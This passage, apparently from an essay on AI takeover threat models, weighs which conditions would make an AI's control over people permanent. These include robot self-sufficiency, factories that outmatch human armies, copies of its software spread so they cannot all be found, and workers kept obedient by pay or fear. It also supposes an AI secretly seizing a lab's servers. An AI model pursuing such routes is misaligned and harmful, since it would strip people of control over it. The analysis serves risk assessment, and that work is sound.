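Still, METR's reason matters more for the point of no return than the word "low" does. If people are safe because AI can't yet do enough, they become less safe each time it improves, unless safeguards improve as well. Anthropic warns in its report that abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic's best tests of this ability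 were no longer informative because models did too well on them.

The physical indicators are more reassuring. Even if an AI had secretly gained control of every server at Anthropic in late 2026, it would have depended on people for all its electricity, chips and repairs, and would have had no army. People could probably have retaken control, though perhaps not before the AI did a lot of damage.

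### Which changes people could reverse

Governments could restore human control of nuclear warning and launch within months if they still had trained crews and working radios. Factories could refit drones with manual controls, but that would take longer. Both would become much harder once the people who know how to operate the old systems had retired.

Robot production can also fall because of strikes on factories, a shortage of magnets or a limit on new robots. But the robots already built would keep working for a year or two, so the fleet would shrink more slowly than production.

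Lost skills are harder to recover. If a country automates its power stations and lets its engineers go, it can't recover their 20 years of experience by passing a law. Dispersed computing is also difficult to undo, because even after closing a data centre, people can't be sure they have found every copy of the software. Industry outside AI control can be lost much faster than it can be built. A magnet plant may take three years to open, but a government that makes a deal with the controller can hand over its plants in a day.

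### Which combinations would be enough

No single indicator settles the outcome. An AI whose factories make 5,000 robots a day could still lose if miners and electricians refused to work. An ordinary army could overrun a self-sufficient AI that builds only 1,000 robots a year. If people lost control of nuclear weapons, they could no longer threaten to use them, but they might still win with drones and strikes.

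Three of the conditions together would probably be enough to make the gap permanent:

- the AI can maintain and expand its machines without people
- its factories and existing fleet outmatch any army that people could raise
- no country outside its control has the industry to supply an offensive

People could no longer win by refusing to work, by fighting or by waiting for help. Nuclear weapons would change little, because using them would more likely ruin both sides than return control to people.

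Industry outside AI control may be the most important of these, because people can use it to change the other two. A free country with its own chip plants and drone factories can keep growing, strike the AI's plants and supply a resistance. It can do this even against a self-sufficient AI, provided the AI hasn't grown too large. If the AI already ruled everywhere, its opponents would have only hidden workshops.

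A weaker combination could be enough if people didn't act in time. Suppose an AI commands most weapons, has spread its computing widely, and has enough human workers who will obey it for pay or out of fear. Because it still needs those workers, they could in principle stop it by refusing to work. But if they keep working until robots can replace them, the AI becomes self-sufficient without having to win a battle. The point of no return would be the last day when enough of them might have refused.
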